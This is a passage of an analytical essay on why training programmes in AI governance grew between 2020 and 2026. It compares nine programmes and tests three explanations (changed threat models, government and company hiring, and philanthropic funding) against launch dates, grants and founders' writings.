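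A compliance job is a sensible choice for a graduate who needs a salary, and it gives them experience of making an organisation follow a rule. After a few years, they might have the experience a regulator wants. A funder who paid for the fellowship to reduce catastrophic risk would have to wait for that move to a regulator, and nobody has followed fellows for long enough to know how many make it.

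## New threat models, new jobs or new money: what explains the change

By a rough estimate, 2.5 governance graduates compete for each opening, yet the programmes keep expanding, so vacancies are unlikely to fully explain the growth. Organisers may have changed their view of the danger, or philanthropists may have started funding governance training. The programmes' dates can help test these explanations, because each implies a different order of events.

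### The programmes compared

The dates in this table are for governance or evaluation training, which some organisations added years after they were founded.

| Programme | Who started it | Known funder | Intended employers | Began | What trainees do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's governance course | Effective altruism group in Cambridge | Open Philanthropy | Any organisation working on AI policy | January 2022 | Read and discuss; some versions add a project |
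| GovAI's fellowship | Governance researchers | Open Philanthropy | Think tanks, governments, AI companies | By summer 2022 | Research for three months |
| Technology Policy Fellowship, later Horizon | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, later others too | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | 2022 | Train, then work in a host office |
| EU Tech Policy Fellowship, later Talos | Training for Good | — | EU institutions, think tanks | 2022 | Train, then in some cases work in a host office |
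| ERA's technical governance stream | Existential-risk programme in Cambridge | Open Philanthropy | AI safety and policy organisations | Summer 2024 | Research with a mentor |
| MATS's governance mentoring | Technical alignment programme | Open Philanthropy | AI safety organisations, governments | Summer 2024 | Research with a mentor |
| TechCongress' AI Safety Fellowship | Nonprofit that places technologists | — | Federal agencies | August–September 2024 | Work in an agency for a year |
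| ARENA's evaluation week | Technical bootcamp | Open Philanthropy | Evaluation organisations, AI companies | September 2024 | Build and run tests |
| MIRI's technical governance fellowship | Former technical alignment institute | — | Partly MIRI itself | Summer 2026 | Research for eight weeks |

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for at least six of the nine programmes, and only TechCongress lacks clear roots in effective altruism or AI safety research. But Open Philanthropy also funded technical training, so its involvement doesn't explain why governance training grew. The programmes differ most in how closely they are tied to an employer. BlueDot can teach people who have no particular job in mind, while Horizon has to find an office that will take each fellow.

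### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an organiser expects dangerous AI systems in five years and a reliable way to align them in ten. Training more alignment researchers might shorten the ten years a little, but probably not by half. A law or treaty could delay the dangerous systems until they can be aligned. An organiser who came to believe this would want to train governance specialists even if nobody was hiring them, since part of their work would be to persuade governments to create the jobs. If this change of mind drove the growth in training, founders should have written about it before the vacancies appeared, some technical organisations should have switched to governance, and cuts in government hiring should have made little difference.

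The jobs explanation is that training grew because governments and AI companies started hiring for this work in 2023. Applicants and funders judge a programme partly by where its graduates end up, so programmes could improve their records by preparing people for these jobs, and more people had a reason to apply. If this is right, new programmes should have followed the vacancies, after a delay for writing a curriculum. Their content should match what employers advertise, and they should shrink when hiring does.

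The courses and bootcamps are free, and the fellowships generally pay their participants, so a programme can grow only as much as its donors will fund. An organiser with several workable ideas will tend to pursue the one a donor likes. If money drove the change, new programmes should appear after grants and calls for proposals, resemble what the calls describe, and grow with the donor's budget.

The timing can't fully settle whether new jobs explain the growth in training. A programme that started before the vacancies can't have been a response to hiring, but its organisers may have been preparing people for jobs they expected governments to create.

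### What founders wrote

*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* set out Open Philanthropy's thinking in late 2020. Muehlhauser, who wrote it and led the organisation's governance work, did not know which policies would help. Tighter American and European regulation, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

This kind of doubt can make a promising grant look poor. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing almost none. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 60% were split evenly between producing almost no benefit and doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Training is less exposed to this problem because the people trained can choose which policies to support once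 they know more. Muehlhauser's priorities already included scholarships and career advice.

The following July, posting as lukeprog (2021), he suggested in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that people build experience and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", when officials and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

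At least one important funder therefore believed in governance well before ChatGPT and the hiring of 2023. But Muehlhauser's post is poor evidence of a change of mind about technical research, because he did not argue that alignment research would finish too late. He reported that people who had worked on AI governance for years disagreed about whether faster AI progress made catastrophe more likely, and even about whether anyone could reliably align a system far more capable than people.

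Launch statements, including the one for BlueDot's governance track, are mostly about gaps in training. GovAI presented its 2023 policy programme as a way to understand "immediately pressing policy issues" while considering their longer-term implications. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* describes a course for graduates of introductory courses. Earlier training had therefore created the demand for it, which none of the three explanations predicts.

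The courses drew on several threat models rather than a single new one. The AI Safety Fundamentals governance course taught alignment as an open technical problem, alongside AI's effects on biosecurity and cybersecurity and the possibility that human decision-makers would lose power.

MIRI is the best example of a change of direction, having turned from technical alignment towards governance in 2023. Some of its fellowship projects assumed an international halt, a policy that makes most sense to someone who doubts that technical work will be ready in time. MATS also added governance partly because of the danger, but it kept most of its places for technical research. Charbel Raphael of ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, described creating a non-technical governance version that was no longer aimed at would-be researchers. This change of audience may or may not reflect a new view of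 the danger.

### Grants and calls for proposals

Money for governance training also came early. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records $593,540 in scholarships from March 2020, after an open call for applications. Before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years, partly "to develop a talent pipeline". In 2021 it called for proposals for outreach projects and advertised its own Technology Policy Fellowship. The dates fit the funding explanation about as well as an early belief in governance, as expected, since Muehlhauser held that belief and also led the grantmaking.

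However, money was not the main limit in those years. Muehlhauser's 2021 post describes a struggle since about 2015 to find enough governance grants worth making. Asked whether the fellowship would continue in *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, an online question session in August 2021, organisers thought the most likely reason to stop was a shortage of people to run it.

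Money was tighter by the time training began to grow quickly. Berger (2024), then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the assets available to the organization fell by about half during 2022. By March 2024 they were still about a quarter below their level at the end of 2021. FTX's charitable fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give away tens of billions of dollars, collapsed in late 2022. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023, but Berger described that year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding".

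In the same year, GovAI doubled its number of fellows, and BlueDot trained more than twice as many people as in 2022. A surge of new money does not explain this growth well, although older grants may have made it possible. Rethink Priorities cancelled its fellowship after FTX collapsed, partly for lack of money, while GovAI, which had Open Philanthropy's support, expanded. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that which organisations could respond to the new interest in AI policy depended on their funding.

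Open Philanthropy published *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT came out. It was the governance team's first request for proposals (RFP). *Request for proposals* invited applications for fellowships, courses and mentoring, and listed GovAI, Horizon, BlueDot, IAPS and Talos among its examples. All five were already running programmes, so the call cannot have prompted them to start.

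New money may have had more effect on technical governance. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, another call from 2024, suggested that training in compute governance (the control of AI chips and computing power) and information security might be neglected. One hypothetical example was a summer fellowship for technical people that mixed AI research with policy questions. By summer 2026, MATS had tracks in technical governance and compute infrastructure, and ERA also had a programme on the security of advanced AI. These closely resemble the call's suggestions, but ERA had a technical governance stream and MATS had planned for technical governance mentors by summer 2024, so the call may have described something organisers already wanted to do.

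Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. GovAI's intake also more than doubled in 2025. For 2026, GovAI planned about 100 fellows, roughly a quarter more than in 2025, while Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to nearly triple. Much of the 2026 money came too late to affect that year's cohorts, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. The totals also don't show how much went to governance training.

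BlueDot Impact looks more responsive to money. It has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. Elsewhere, funders can have plenty of money but too few people to hand it out. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it recruited more staff through a post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

Money is hard to treat as a separate cause, because changes in beliefs and in government policy both led Coefficient Giving to make larger grants. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grants now expects transformative AI sooner and wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. In 2024, Berger cited the new legislation, international meetings and safety institutes as signs that work on AI risk had become more practical.

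### The change of course in Washington

The federal dismissals after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 are a natural test of whether new jobs explain the growth in training. Political interest had already weakened. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, noted that California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill and that Schumer's forums had led to no meaningful legislation in 2024. A more organised lobby against AI safety regulation had also appeared.

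Several programmes aimed at Washington grew in 2025 and 2026, when they should have shrunk if training followed vacancies. FIG's *AI Policy* page invited applications until 8 March 2025 for a part-time research fellowship whose projects included proposing how the US executive branch should regulate AI. GovAI opened its first Washington fellowship that October, and Horizon's 2026 cohort was its largest yet.

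This result counts against a simple version of the jobs explanation, though less heavily than it first appears. Programmes commit money and staff a year or more ahead, and in spring 2024 GovAI was expecting a grant to cover most of its costs for two years. The 2026 cohorts are a better test because organisers had more time to react before planning them. Horizon's growth is also weaker evidence than GovAI's, since an agency that cannot afford to hire may be especially glad of a fellow whose salary someone else pays. GovAI's graduates need regular jobs, although they can find them in London, Brussels or Congress as well as in federal agencies.

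The political change had a clearer effect on who the programmes were for. GovAI stressed political breadth, while Horizon and MATS sought people with experience of government or national security. Organisers seem to have adapted to the new administration rather than abandoned their work in Washington.

Funders didn't abandon governance either, though their technical grants grew quickly. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a pace that Berger later called too slow. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025. Berger's main reason was that more capable models let researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour. He was disappointed by policy progress but did not present technical research as a substitute for it.

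Coefficient Giving closed its governance call in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff would spend more time finding gaps in the field themselves, and that total giving to governance should keep growing that year. By September it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Training for Washington therefore grew while both the money and the belief in governance remained, so it is impossible to tell from the events of 2025 which mattered more.

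### Reasons given afterwards

Nobody seems to have published a survey of why organisers or entrants chose governance over technical research. The available interviews fit several explanations at once. On BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories*, David Conrad describes leaving a chain of premium pet resorts in Australia and eventually helping to build Talos. Burnout, the pandemic and a growing sense of responsibility led him away from business. He had trouble finding meaningful work in AI policy without a technical background, but courses and mentors helped him.

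Conrad's account may be accurate, but podcasts about career changes mostly feature people whose change worked out. People also tend to remember a messy decision as more orderly than it was, and few would say they chose a field because it had grants. Berger was likewise judging his own organisation when he said that policymakers would have acted more slowly without Open Philanthropy's early work on AI risk, though he may be right.

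Launch statements are useful because founders wrote them at the time, but they are also advertisements. Those written after July 2024 need extra caution because applicants to the governance call had to show a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk. An organiser who wanted funding therefore had good reason to emphasise the danger, whatever the original motive.

Application forms would be better evidence, because people fill them in before they know how their careers will turn out. BlueDot used its 2022 alignment forms to find out who had already hoped to work in AI safety. A governance programme could ask applicants when they became interested, what they think could go wrong and which jobs they have in mind, then publish the totals each year. A change in threat models would then show up separately from a change in career prospects.

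### Which programmes fit which explanation

A combination of the three explanations fits most of the dates. By 2020 or 2021, a few funders and organisers thought that governance would matter, and they trained small numbers of people for jobs that mostly did not exist yet. After ChatGPT's release, governments and a much larger pool of applicants took an interest, and programmes that already taught governance could expand at once. Technical programmes such as MATS took longer because they had to find new mentors. The largest funding arrived after most of the programmes had started.

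BlueDot's governance course and GovAI's fellowship follow this pattern closely. So does Talos, which began while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, when its organisers could only guess how many jobs the law would create. The causes are harder to separate for the Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy held the belief, designed the programme and paid for the posts, so the fellows had work without any host creating a vacancy.

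Actual hiring best explains TechCongress' AI Safety Fellowship, since TechCongress created it to help agencies carry out a particular executive order. Hiring also explains ARENA's evaluation week well, which came over a year after Britain began recruiting evaluators. But philanthropy helped develop the subject that ARENA taught. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $25 million on better tests of AI agents, and that governments and AI companies were using some of the tests.

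ERA narrowed its focus from existential risks in general to AI alone, and its grants changed in the same way between 2023 and 2024. Funders may have prompted this change, but ERA may have proposed it itself. MIRI's is the only programme in the table that seems to stem mainly from a changed view of the danger, and even that fellowship came three years after the organisation turned to governance.

The mixed account also implies that if Coefficient Giving cut its budget sharply while governments kept hiring, most of these programmes would shrink, as Rethink Priorities' did after FTX collapsed. Nobody can check this yet. If the programmes instead quickly found other donors or persuaded employers to pay, philanthropy would have mattered less than its share of the funding suggests.
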